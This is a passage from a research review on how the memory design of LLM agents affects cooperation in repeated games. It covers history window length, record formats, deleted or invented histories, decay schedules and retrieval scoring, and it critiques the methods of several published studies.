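| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.9% | 17.6 | Formed a large, stable cluster of cooperators |
| 1 | 26.0% | 3.8 | Formed clusters that repeatedly collapsed |
| 2 | 13.9% | 2.7 | Formed a few early groups, then drifted apart |
| 3 | 7.8% | 2.5 | Scattered quickly and defected |

At k = 0, these agents nearly always cooperated, while most of those in *The Memory Curse* defected most of the time. Zero means different things in the two studies. Liu and colleagues' agents with k = 0 knew nothing about what their partners had done. Hishiki and colleagues' agents with a window of zero still saw whether each neighbour was currently cooperating or defecting, which is enough to copy a neighbour's latest move, as tit-for-tat does, or to move away from a defector.

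A decision made with no record of past rounds is close to a one-shot game, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. The low cooperation rates at a true zero are therefore expected, but they depend on how the model answers. When Liu and colleagues had agents choose without reasoning first, all seven models cooperated in at least 87% of prisoner's dilemma decisions at k = 0. The printed prompt for these agents also includes the statement that the partner will see the current action in later rounds. If the researchers kept that statement at k = 0, it was false, because the partner saw nothing.

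So the window of zero in the simulation is better compared with k = 1 in the sweep, where every model cooperated in at least 99% of decisions in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini's 90% cooperation with a window of zero agrees with that result. But one more round of history reduced Gemini's cooperation to 26%, while six of the seven models in the sweep still cooperated in at least 96% of decisions with three rounds in view.

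The model is only one possible reason for the gap. In the simulation, mutual defection cost each player a point, and an agent without neighbours lost nothing, so leaving was better than staying among defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma of Liu and colleagues, players could neither leave nor lose points. The history that Hishiki and colleagues added also listed the agent's payoff from each encounter, so a past defection appeared as a loss, such as −0.2. Because an agent made a single choice for all its neighbours, it could punish one defector only by also defecting against every cooperating neighbour. Those cooperators then had a defection in their own records, and retaliation could spread through a whole cluster in a way it can't when agents play in pairs.

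The model does matter, though. When Hishiki and colleagues ran the same simulation on Gemma 3:4b, a small open-weight model from Google, cooperation rose with more history instead of falling. It went from 28% with no history to 56%, 63% and 77% with one, two and three rounds, although it swung widely within each trial. Both models played under the same rules, so the game alone can't explain why Gemini's cooperation fell. Gemma 3:4b's cooperation could still fall with a longer history. In the sweep, the larger Gemma-3-12B rose from 1% to 51% in the trust game between k = 0 and k = 2, then fell to 10% at k = 80.

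### One round or two, in newer models

All seven models in the sweep came out before 2026, and Mistral-7B is much older and weaker than the rest. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used very short windows and somewhat stronger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They described the previous round in the prompt and asked for the next move, instead of letting the models play. They asked 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes of that round, and 50 times for the opening move. The options had the neutral names L and R.

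This method avoids the problem with the perfect scores in the sweep, because every model has to respond to a defection even if none would have happened in play. GPT-4o cooperated after mutual cooperation and defected after any other outcome, which is the one-round version of grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only when the other player had just exploited it, and cooperated again after mutual defection.

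Pal and colleagues then described the last two rounds to the models instead of just one. If the latest round was mutual cooperation, four of the five models cooperated regardless of what had happened before it. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, defected if the other player had exploited it in the earlier round. Seeing one more round made it retaliate for longer against a partner who had already returned to cooperation, which is a small grudge in the sense used here.

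The same five models also played each other in ten-round games with the full history visible. When the prompt gave ten as the minimum number of rounds, all of them cooperated in every round of every game. Judged by those scores alone, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 behave identically, although one of them never forgives. Two rounds of history are also far fewer than 80, so it is still unknown whether cooperation by GPT-5 or Claude would decline as GPT-OSS-20B's did.

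### What shorter games could have found

Two memory windows of different lengths show an agent different records only once there are more past rounds than the shorter window holds. An agent with k = 10 and one with k = 80 read the same list of moves through round 11. In a ten-round game, an agent has only nine past rounds to see when it makes its last decision, so all windows of nine or more rounds show it the same record.

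Short games limited what most of the earlier research could detect. Liu and colleagues write that earlier studies of repeated games typically ran for no more than ten rounds, and they count the 2025 study by Akata and colleagues among them. That study's best-known result, as Hishiki and colleagues summarize it, is that GPT-4 always defects after a single defection by its opponent. Ten rounds are enough to see that reaction, but not to find out what GPT-4 would do if the same defection were followed by forty rounds of good behaviour.

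Short games also often end before a slip occurs. At the 1% slip rate used in the previous section, most ten-round games contain no slips, while a 500-round game contains ten on average. A model that would retaliate for 80 rounds after a slip can look perfectly cooperative in a ten-round game because no slip occurred.

A longer game doesn't help cooperation if the partner never changes. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had four models play 20 rounds against a scripted opponent that always defected. From round 14 on, some agents saw only the last three or seven rounds, while a control group saw the full record. Cooperation didn't recover in any group, and the researchers conclude that the agents had settled into a pattern of retaliation that continued after the evidence for it was gone.

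But the shorter records still showed this opponent defecting in every round, whether the agent saw the last three or the last seven, so defecting was still the best response. The groups also differed very little. Each made 288 decisions after the cut, and the reported rates work out to 57 cooperative choices with the full record, 59 with three rounds and 53 with seven. A shorter window has a chance of restoring cooperation only if the partner stopped defecting before the cut.

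The table lists what each design can and can't reveal about the history window.

| Study | Length of game | Windows compared | Partner | What the design can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Probably 500 rounds | 0 to 80 | Copies with the same window | Effects of long windows, but only where defections occur |
| Hishiki and colleagues | 500 steps | 0 to 3 | Up to 99 moving neighbours | Effects of the first few rounds of history |
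| Pal and colleagues, single decisions | No game played | 1 and 2 | Described in the prompt | Reactions to a defection one or two rounds old |
| Pal and colleagues, full games | 10 rounds | Full record only | All five models | Nothing about windows, since the window never varied |
| Monoli and colleagues | 20 rounds | 3, 7 and full, from round 14 | Always defects | Whether less history brings back cooperation with a partner who never cooperates |

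## How the record of past rounds is written

The program determines both how many past rounds an agent sees and how it records them. Two agents that see the same number of rounds can get records that allow quite different strategies.

### One history in four forms

Suppose two agents have played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3, 5, 1 and 0). Player 2 defected in rounds 4 and 5. Our agent retaliated in rounds 5 and 6, and both have cooperated since. Here are four invented records of that history, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

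| Form | What our agent reads before round 11 |
| --- | --- |
| Transcript (own move first) | R1 C/C, R2 C/C, R3 C/C, R4 C/D, R5 D/D, R6 D/C, R7 C/C, R8 C/C, R9 C/C, R10 C/C |
| Counts | Both cooperated: 7. Only Player 2 defected: 1. Only you defected: 1. Both defected: 1. |
| Payoffs only | Your points by round: 3, 3, 3, 0, 1, 5, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Prose account | You and Player 2 got on well until Player 2 betrayed you. After a short conflict, you both went back to cooperating. |

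The next table lists the strategies an agent could follow using each record. Rule B, introduced earlier, defects when the partner has defected in at least 20% of the visible rounds.

| Strategy | Transcript | Counts | Payoffs only | Prose account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grim trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Punish only a partner who defected first | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

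The transcript contains all the information needed here, though the model has to do its own counting. An agent that reads only counts can't play tit-for-tat, because it can't tell which outcome came last. It also can't tell who defected first. The counts would be identical if our agent had defected in round 4 and Player 2 had retaliated in rounds 5 and 6.

Each of the four outcomes gives our agent a different number of points, so an agent that knows the rules can work out both moves in every round from the list of payoffs. It can't do this from a running total. Our agent has 27 points, but it would also have 27 if it had cooperated all ten times and Player 2 had defected once. In the three-player public goods game described earlier, even round-by-round payoffs are ambiguous. A player gets 1.5 points when all three contribute, and also when it keeps its own point and only one of the others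 contributes.

A prose account's usefulness to an agent depends on who wrote it. This one leaves out whether Player 2 defected once or twice. An agent following Rule B needs to know, because with ten visible rounds it forgives one defection and punishes two. The account also describes the defection as a betrayal, which none of the other records do. If a program instead filled in a prose template that names every move, the agent would have the same information as in the transcript.

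### Choices that leave the length alone

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, distinguish changing a simulation from changing only how the program presents it to the model. Turning a table into equivalent prose changes only the presentation. Many choices about how to write the record seem to do the same, but they also change what the agent knows, or at least what it can easily find.

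Tewolde and colleagues and Hishiki and colleagues both list the newest round first, as do the prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), which compares open models with people over 100 rounds. An agent playing tit-for-tat then finds the last move at the top, while one trying to work out who started a conflict has to read further down. None of the experiments discussed here isolates the effect of order. In the 100-round study, the model also reads that the history is "for reference only, not a rule to follow" and that it should choose from its "overall impression" of the interaction. That wording seems likely to push a model towards something like Rule B and away from copying the last move.

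The labels for actions are another such choice. The same study calls the two actions blue and yellow, and Tewolde and colleagues use A0 and A1, so that the model is less likely to recognize a famous game and repeat material about it from its training texts. Using the word "defected" in the record partly undoes the benefit of neutral labels.

A record that leaves out the agent's own moves hides how the other player responded to them. In the ten-round example, Player 2 cooperated in round 6 while our agent was still retaliating, and cooperated again in round 7. A record of Player 2's moves alone would show two defections followed by five acts of cooperation. Our agent couldn't tell from it that Player 2 had not retaliated after being punished, which is probably the best evidence in the history that Player 2 is trying to restore cooperation.

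With several partners, the program also needs a rule for handling each partner's history. Hishiki and colleagues store each past encounter under the neighbour involved and keep it after that neighbour moves out of range, so an agent can recognize an old defector when it meets one again. In the 100-round study, one condition changes the opponent across rounds and gives the agent no history specific to that opponent, so the agent can't reward or punish anyone in particular.

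### Changing only the format

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test in a social dilemma. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The researchers gave them the history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics, and ran each condition 30 times. They also varied how the prompt framed the game (neutrally, in moral terms or in terms of risk) and how it laid out the agent's persona, a short description of the character the model should adopt.

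The table shows the largest difference in cooperation rate, in percentage points, between any two versions of each. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format of the history | 6.2* | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3* | 3.3* | 9.0 | 8.8* |
| Format of the persona | 75.2* | 77.7* | 36.0* | 7.7* |

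The format of the history affected cooperation much less than the format of the persona. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of decisions when its instructions to be strategic and maximize its payoff were in a plain paragraph, and in 23.0% when the same persona was in a bullet list. For Gemini, the difference between history formats was 13.8 points, which is larger than GPT-5.2's but not statistically significant, so the true effect could be zero or fairly large.

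These results are good evidence that rewriting a short history usually doesn't change cooperation much, but weaker evidence about histories that are long or have many defections. The record is empty in round 1, so its format can affect at most nine of the ten decisions, whereas the persona is present from the start. And when a pair cooperates 98% of the time, the record contains nearly the same information in every format.

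The partner can also change the size of a formatting effect. Switching the persona from a paragraph to a bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against four scripted opponents, compared with 75 points against a copy of itself. For DeepSeek, the effect was about 9 points smaller against a copy than against the scripted opponents. Ye and colleagues did this analysis only for the persona, but the same could happen with the history, since each agent's move goes into the record that the other reads next. Testing record formats against a scripted partner may therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect between two agents.

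### CoopEval: the same partner or a new one each round

The *CoopEval* benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues compares ways of getting agents to cooperate, two of which depend on what the record contains. Six model versions played the four types of game that Liu and colleagues used. When partners stayed fixed, the models played in every combination. The prompts showed the last three rounds and gave the chance of another round as 80%.

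Under "repetition", an agent keeps the same partner or partners and sees a plain list of everyone's moves, without payoffs. Under "reputation", it meets new partners at random each round and reads about their earlier games with others. In one version, Reputation+, it also reads about those partners' past partners, and about the partners of those past partners. The printed reputation prompt gives the points from each match and nests one history inside another, so the agent has to keep track of several numbered players across a branching list.

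The scores below are average payoffs across the four games, not cooperation rates. They are rescaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Condition | What the agent can read about its partner | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single game | Nothing | 0.07 |
| Repetition | Their recent rounds together | 0.59 |
| Reputation− | The partner's recent rounds with others | 0.32 |
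| Reputation+ | The same, plus the histories of those others | 0.23 |

So changing partners removed much of the benefit of having a record. Tewolde and colleagues tried five combinations of window length and continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition beat both forms of reputation in all five.

The format may have contributed, but the comparison can't show how much, because the game changed too. An agent that meets a new partner each round can't count on punishing a cheat itself and has to rely on others to do it. A defection in a stranger's record is also harder to interpret, because the stranger may have exploited a cooperator or punished a cheat, and under Reputation− the agent can't find out which.

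Reputation+ supplies that missing information but scored lower than Reputation−. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra history, or the way they wrote it, did more harm than good. The evidence for this is mixed. The gap was widest in the trust game, but in the prisoner's dilemma Reputation+ did better in two of the five combinations. The evidence favoring repetition over reputation is much stronger than the evidence against the extra history.

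Tewolde and colleagues also report that, under reputation, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet. Only partners in the opening round have no history, so this also compares the opening round with later rounds, when agents may have met defectors. The difference therefore may not show a failure to reward good behaviour. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

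A cleaner test would keep the partner fixed and write the same three rounds in both layouts. Any difference in cooperation would then come from the record format alone.

### Larger effects in other tasks

Researchers had found that record format matters a great deal in tasks with no partner. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, used "bandit" problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and has to balance trying new ones against using the best so far. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many prompts. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a history that the program had already condensed into summary statistics. A later bandit study, *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), also notes that such statistics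 help. In that study, models could pick the best option from a history in small problems but did worse in moderately sized ones.

The advice to summarize doesn't carry over directly to cooperation. In a standard bandit problem, the number of tries and the average reward for each option contain everything useful, because the options don't react to the player. A partner in a prisoner's dilemma does react, and the agent needs the order of moves to see how. Counts alone leave out that order, so they don't show who defected first.

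*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) used a game closer to a social dilemma, in which 18 GPT-4o agents chose driving routes for 40 rounds. Each of two outer routes combined a road with a fixed cost of 210 and a road that cost each driver 10 times the number of drivers on it. In one version, a free link joined the two variable-cost roads, so drivers could avoid both fixed costs. With 18 drivers, a variable-cost road never costs more than 180, so the link route always costs a driver less. But if everyone takes it, each driver's cost is 360, compared with 300 if they split evenly between the outer routes.

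The researchers tested eight ways of recording the same game. "Regret" here means how much more the agent would have earned that round on its best route. The table shows the average number of agents, out of 18, that took the link route.

| What the record included | Running chat with the model's earlier replies | List of results without those replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoffs, everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
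| Payoffs, own route only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own route only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Goodyear and colleagues call the format in the right-hand column "summarized", but it still lists every round. It omits the model's own earlier reasoning, so the prompt is also shorter and tidier. When the record included payoffs, this change alone moved six to eight agents onto the link route.

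Staying off the link helps the group only if drivers also spread out, so the 4.7 in the top row does not show cooperation. If all 18 crowd onto one outer route, each loses 390. Goodyear and colleagues read the agents' replies and suspect that the running chat led to errors, often because agents considered only the previous round, but they call this evidence anecdotal. They wanted agents to play the game-theoretic equilibrium. In this game, that means every driver takes the link route and all end up worse off, so a record that helps agents find their own best move can hurt the group.

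They also point out that earlier studies of repeated games used either tables or running chats, with no common standard, which makes results hard to compare. But this difference can't explain every conflicting result. They mention one study that found GPT-4 unforgiving and another that found Llama 2 more cooperative than people, and they classify both as using tables.

The findings on regret suggest most clearly that the format of the record could distort the results of cooperation experiments. Defecting always earns more points than cooperating in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so a regret record would show 0 for every defection and a positive number for every act of cooperation. Our agent's ten rounds would read 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, with 0s only in the two rounds when it defected. Goodyear and colleagues didn't test this in a prisoner's dilemma. If GPT-4o responded as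 it did on the roads, it would defect more, and a researcher who overlooked the record format could easily attribute that to the model.

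## Deleting, fading and replacing memories of betrayal

A program can change which events a record contains without changing its format. It can delete a partner's defection, let it expire, or replace it with something else. If the agent then cooperates again, it hasn't necessarily forgiven its partner, because it may no longer have any record of the defection.

### Forgetting and forgiving

An agent forgives a defection if it cooperates while the defection is still in the text it reads, and forgets a defection if the text no longer contains it. In the notation used earlier, forgiving depends on how the model with weights θ responds to M(h), and forgetting depends on what M leaves out of h.

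Two hypothetical models can behave identically while following different rules. Suppose their partner defects in round 5 and cooperates in every other round. One model defects whenever it can see any defection by its partner, and the other defects only if its partner has defected within the last three rounds.

| Memory design | Model that never forgives | Model that forgives after three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
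| k = 3 | Defects in rounds 6 to 8 | Defects in rounds 6 to 8 |
| k = 10 | Defects in rounds 6 to 15 | Defects in rounds 6 to 8 |
| k = 3, with a reminder of the defection in round 20 | Defects in rounds 6 to 8, and again in round 20 | Defects in rounds 6 to 8 |

With k = 3, the two models make the same moves for the whole game. Using a longer window or reminding the agent of the old defection distinguishes them. A second defection can also distinguish them. If the partner defects again in round 25, an agent that remembers round 5 can punish the partner more harshly as a repeat offender, while an agent that has forgotten has to treat the new defection as the first.

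The usual measure of forgiveness is the probability of cooperating after a defection. Looking only at the next round partly avoids the problem, because any agent with k of at least 1 can still see the defection. But the measure then doesn't capture grudges, which are about older defections.

### A short memory against a long one

Liu and colleagues paired copies of the same model, giving Player 1 a window of two rounds and Player 2 a window of 80. They call the agent with the short window a "forgiver" and its partner a "grudge-holder". The table gives cooperation rates in the trust game, in percent, with the equal-window results from the main sweep for comparison.

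| Model | Both k = 2 | Mixed pair: Player 1 (k = 2) | Mixed pair: Player 2 (k = 80) | Both k = 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51 | 38 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | 32 | 13 | 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45 | 32 | 4 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 41 | 31 | 35 |

The agent with the long window cooperated less in all five models, by 28 points for Llama-4-Scout. This comparison is better controlled than the main sweep in one respect, because the two players have the same weights, played in the same game, and differ only in how much of its history their windows include.

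But the two players also have different roles, since only one player in this trust game can gain by defecting against a cooperator. Player 1 has the short memory window in all the printed results, so if the role affects cooperation, it accounts for some of the gap. Swapping the windows between the players would show how much.

The public goods game doesn't have this problem, since all three players face the same payoffs. When one agent with k = 2 played two with k = 80, the window had a clear effect in two of the five models. GPT-OSS-20B contributed in 38% of decisions with the short window and 5% with the long one, and Mistral-7B contributed in 71% and 49%. The gap was 5 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B and 1 point or less for the two Llama models.

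Agents with short windows may cooperate because they forgive their partners or because they have forgotten the defections. In the trust game, Llama-4-Scout's Player 2 cooperated in only 4% of rounds, so Player 1's two-round window can have been free of Player 2's defections in at most about 4% of rounds. Yet Player 1 cooperated in 32% of rounds, so in at least about 28% of rounds it cooperated even though it could see a recent defection.

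This agent therefore fits the definition of "forgiver" used here. But the same model hardly ever forgave when it could see 80 rounds, so its willingness to forgive wasn't a fixed property. Forgetting the older defections seems to have made it more willing to forgive the recent ones, much as a shorter record did for the students Ma and colleagues tested.

Liu and colleagues also argue that a single agent with a long memory spreads distrust through a group. Their results support this for some models. Replacing one of three short-window agents with a long-window one reduced the group's contributions from 47% to 28% for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 76% to 62% for Mistral-7B. But Llama-4-Scout's groups contributed slightly more when mixed, rising from 83% with no long-window agents to 89% with one and 90% with two. With three, contributions fell to 46%, and the runs varied widely.

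### Replacing betrayals with invented cooperation

The opening section described a trust game experiment in which 78 of the 80 visible rounds showed invented cooperation. The table compares the cooperation rates (in percent) from that experiment with those for 80 real rounds and for only two real rounds.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
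| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 51 | 84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 29 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 51 | 97 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2 | 45 | 88 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 38 | 45 |

The 80-round prompts are equally long whether or not the record is true, so length alone can't be what keeps cooperation low, and the record's content matters. Liu and colleagues say the experiment rules out an effect of length, but they never varied the length while keeping the mix of cooperation and defection the same, so a longer record might still strengthen whatever effect its content has.

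Another version, in the traveler's dilemma, isolates the effect of content more cleanly because it compares two false histories. In one, both players had always made the highest claim, 5. The other mixed rounds where both claimed 5 with rounds where both claimed 2, in proportions based on the agents' real play. When each history ended with two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 42% of decisions after the all-5 history and 3% after the mixed one. Mistral-7B fell from 52% to 29%. Gemma-3-12B fell only from 99% to 94%, and the two Llama models cooperated almost every time after either history.

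None of this tests natural forgetting, as the middle column of the table above shows. Removing 78 rounds from memory raised Llama-4-Scout's cooperation from 2% to 45%, and replacing them with invented cooperative rounds raised it to 88%. The agent lost the same 78 real rounds in both cases, so forgetting can't explain the extra 43 points. Most likely, the invented rounds gave the agent a reason to trust its partner.

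Forgetting alone leaves a gap in an agent's record. People sometimes fill such gaps wrongly, but the participants tested by Stevens and colleagues made mistakes both for and against their partners, while the invented records err only in the partner's favour. Replacing the 78 rounds with 78 lines reading "no record" would test forgetting more closely, and would keep the prompt about as long without adding any evidence.

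The recovery also depended on hiding nearly all the real rounds. As Liu and colleagues showed Llama-4-Scout more of them, its cooperation fell from 88% with two real rounds to 71% with ten, 46% with 20 and 12% with 40. Even with 40 real rounds, at least half of what it read showed mutual cooperation. A certain number of defections might outweigh any amount of cooperation. But the real rounds were always the newest, so the agent may equally have been giving less weight to older cooperation. Scattering the real rounds among the invented ones would separate the two explanations.

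These results also do not show that rewriting the record would be good for an agent. The agent's partner was a copy of itself, which could return its cooperation. Against a partner that defected every time, the agent would keep reading about 78 rounds of friendship while losing points.

### Deleting the record of an opponent who keeps defecting

Monoli and colleagues deleted memories instead of replacing them in the 20-round games against a constant defector described earlier. The models were GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Besides the control group and the groups whose records were cut to the last three or seven rounds, one group had a program that removed the opponent's defections from the record.

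Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the evidence of defections "deepens the collapse of cooperation". The table shows the change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, from the rounds before the cut to the rounds after it. The last column covers the half of the runs in which the agents never received any game history, so there was nothing to delete.

| What happened at round 14 | All runs | Agents with a history | Agents without one |
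| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (control) | −5.4 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Opponent's defections removed | −5.1 | −4.2 | −6.0 |
| Cut to the last 3 rounds | −4.4 | −7.0 | −1.7 |
| Cut to the last 7 rounds | −7.0 | −9.2 | −4.9 |

Cooperation also fell in the control group, and by more than in two of the three groups with deletions. Only the k = 7 group had a larger fall, 1.7 points more than the control group's. Each group made 672 decisions before the cut and 288 after it. If those decisions were independent, the standard error of a difference between two groups' changes would be about 4 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 1.7. Setting k = 7 leaves the agent with more of its record than k = 3 does, although Monoli and colleagues describe k = 7 as the most aggressive deletion.

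Decisions within one game aren't really independent, so the figure of 4 points is only a guide. The last column is a check on it. Groups of agents without a history differed by up to 5 points, even though deletion could not affect them. Among agents with a history, cooperation fell less in every deletion group than in the control group. This is the opposite of the published conclusion, but the gaps are again too small to say that deletion helped.

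Even the overall decline mostly reflects how the researchers divided the game. Agents with a history all cooperated in the opening round, before the opponent had done anything, and nearly all defected in the next. The opening round counts towards their average cooperation rate before the cut, raising it from about 10.4% to 16.8%. The rate after the cut was about 9.2%. Cooperation had collapsed long before round 14, so it had little room to fall further.

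Their measure of forgiveness needs correcting as well. They report that the probability of cooperating after a defection fell from 8.3% to 7.1%, and treat this as the response to a defection by the opponent. But their table also includes 650 cases before the cut in which the previous move was cooperation. The opponent never cooperated, so these previous moves must be the agent's own, and the reported figures give the probability that an agent cooperates after its own defection. Since the opponent defected in every round, every decision after the first followed an opponent's defection, and the forgiveness rate is the cooperation rate from the second round on. This rate, calculated from the published counts, is about 22% before the cut and 20% after it.

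The deletions didn't remove the evidence for long. The shortened records still showed only defections. Where the program removed the defections, Monoli and colleagues describe the history as "briefly cleared", which suggests that new defections soon replaced them. In half of the runs, the agents also wrote reflections on the game, and the deletion left those in the prompt.

This would become a test of forgetting if the opponent defected in the first six rounds and then cooperated. At round 14, an agent that remembers only the last seven rounds would see only cooperation, while one with the full record would still see the six defections. If the agent with the shorter record cooperated more, forgetting would have restored cooperation, but if both cooperated equally, the agent with the full record would have forgiven the defections.

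### Memories that fade with age

The experiments above removed or rewrote memories all at once. Memory systems for long-running assistants usually work more gradually, by giving each stored memory a weight that falls as the memory ages. The simplest schedule is exponential decay. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, a framework for selective forgetting, write it as

retention(t) = e^(−λt)

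where t is the time since something last reinforced the memory, and λ (lambda) sets the speed of decay. The weight halves over any interval of 0.69/λ.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe a more flexible schedule, the Weibull curve, which they take from earlier work by Huang and colleagues:

w(t) = e^(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last retrieved the memory, η (eta) sets the time scale and κ (kappa) sets the shape. When κ = 1, the weight decays exponentially. With a larger κ it falls slowly at first and then quickly, and with a smaller κ it falls quickly at first and then slowly. In this framework, the program deletes or archives a memory once its weight falls below a threshold.

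The next table shows the weight of a single defection under three such schedules, each set to halve that weight in the first 20 rounds. The 0.10 threshold is invented.

| Rounds since the defection | Weibull, κ = 2 | Exponential (κ = 1) | Weibull, κ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
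| Falls below 0.10 after | 37 rounds | 67 rounds | 221 rounds |

Three forgetting schedules with the same half-life therefore keep the memory of the defection for very different lengths of time. A paper that reports only the half-life of its agents' memories leaves out most of what a reader needs to predict how long a betrayal will affect their cooperation.

However, the memory doesn't fade gradually in the agent's prompt, because the program either includes it or leaves it out. The weight matters only when the program uses it to delete the memory or to rank it against others for retrieval. If the program only deletes, the full record of the defection stays in the prompt until its weight crosses the threshold, and then it disappears. In that case, a memory that is never retrieved lasts for a fixed number of rounds, as it would in a history window. In these examples, the window would be 36,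 66 or 220 rounds long.

Retrieval changes this because both formulas measure time from the memory's last use, not from the event. An agent that meets an old partner again has an obvious reason to retrieve what that partner did. If it retrieves the memory of a defection every 20 rounds, the memory's weight never falls below 0.50 and the program never deletes it. These schedules therefore delete a memory of betrayal only after the agent has stopped retrieving it, so the ones it acts on most remain.

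### Deletion by low use

Some programs consider more than age. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, store a conversation as a network of linked items, such as people, events and preferences. After every 400 turns of conversation, their program gives each item a score:

score = 0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × links + 0.20 × newness

Recency halves every 90 days after the program last uses the item. Frequency reflects how often the program has used the item, and the links value reflects how many other items connect to it. Newness halves every 1,000 turns after the item enters the store. The program deletes any item that scores below 0.10.

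This rule would never delete anything in a laboratory game. A game of 500 rounds might take a few hours, and a 90-day half-life has almost no effect in that time. Recency alone keeps the score at about 0.35, well above the threshold. In an assistant that handles ten turns a day, the memory of a defection would last about 230 days if it had no links and was never used again. A cooperation result from the experiment might therefore not carry over to the assistant, because only the assistant would lose memories.

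Rusu and colleagues tested their rule on 500 questions about long chat histories. Applying it once removed 9.8% of the 27,021 items in a store. The share of answers that a model judged correct went from 30.0% to 28.4%. This difference could be chance, but it could also be a loss of up to 3.8 points. Gu and colleagues tested their framework on records from a customer service assistant at China Mobile, and report faster access, less irrelevant content and the removal of harmful material. Lam and colleagues present their framework as a conceptual design.

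These tests cover question answering, storage and security. None involves a partner who can defect, so they provide no evidence about whether a schedule makes an agent more forgiving. A rule could do well on all of them and still delete the one defection that mattered or keep it permanently.

The three curves in the table above could be used to test forgiveness directly. A scripted partner would defect once and then cooperate for the rest of a long game, while the agent's program applied one of the schedules and retrieved nothing in between. The program would have to delete the agent's own retaliation along with the defection, because a remembered retaliation could keep the conflict going by itself. If the agent resumes cooperating only when the defection disappears, after 37, 67 or 221 rounds depending on the schedule, it has forgotten the defection rather than forgiven it. The evidence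 for forgiveness would be that the agent resumes cooperating after the same number of rounds under all three schedules, while the defection is still in its memory.

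## Retrieval: which past encounters come back

Once an agent's stored memories no longer fit in the prompt, the program selects a few for each decision, and these are the model's only information about its partner. An agent can therefore store a partner's defection for a whole game and never act on it. Researchers have described the selection rules in detail but have rarely measured how they affect cooperation.

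### How *Generative Agents* scores a memory

Many later systems follow the retrieval rule in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which simulated 25 characters in a small town. Each character's program keeps a list of everything the character perceives, recording when each event happened and when the program last retrieved that entry. The full list doesn't fit in the model's context window, so before each decision the program scores every memory in three ways.

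Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for each game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. After t hours it is 0.995^t, which halves about every 138 hours, or just under six days.

Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the program first stores the memory. The prompt includes brushing teeth as an example of a 1, and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10.

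Relevance measures how closely the memory matches the present situation. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The program then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is higher when the texts have similar meanings.

The program then rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

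Park and colleagues set all three weights (the α's) to 1. Their system adds the highest-scoring memories to the prompt until it is full. With a large enough context window, every memory would fit and the scores would not affect which ones are included, but several later systems include a fixed number of memories instead.

Most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme, according to the survey *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) applies a weighted rule of this kind to agents that host and attend social events.

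### An old betrayal against recent favours

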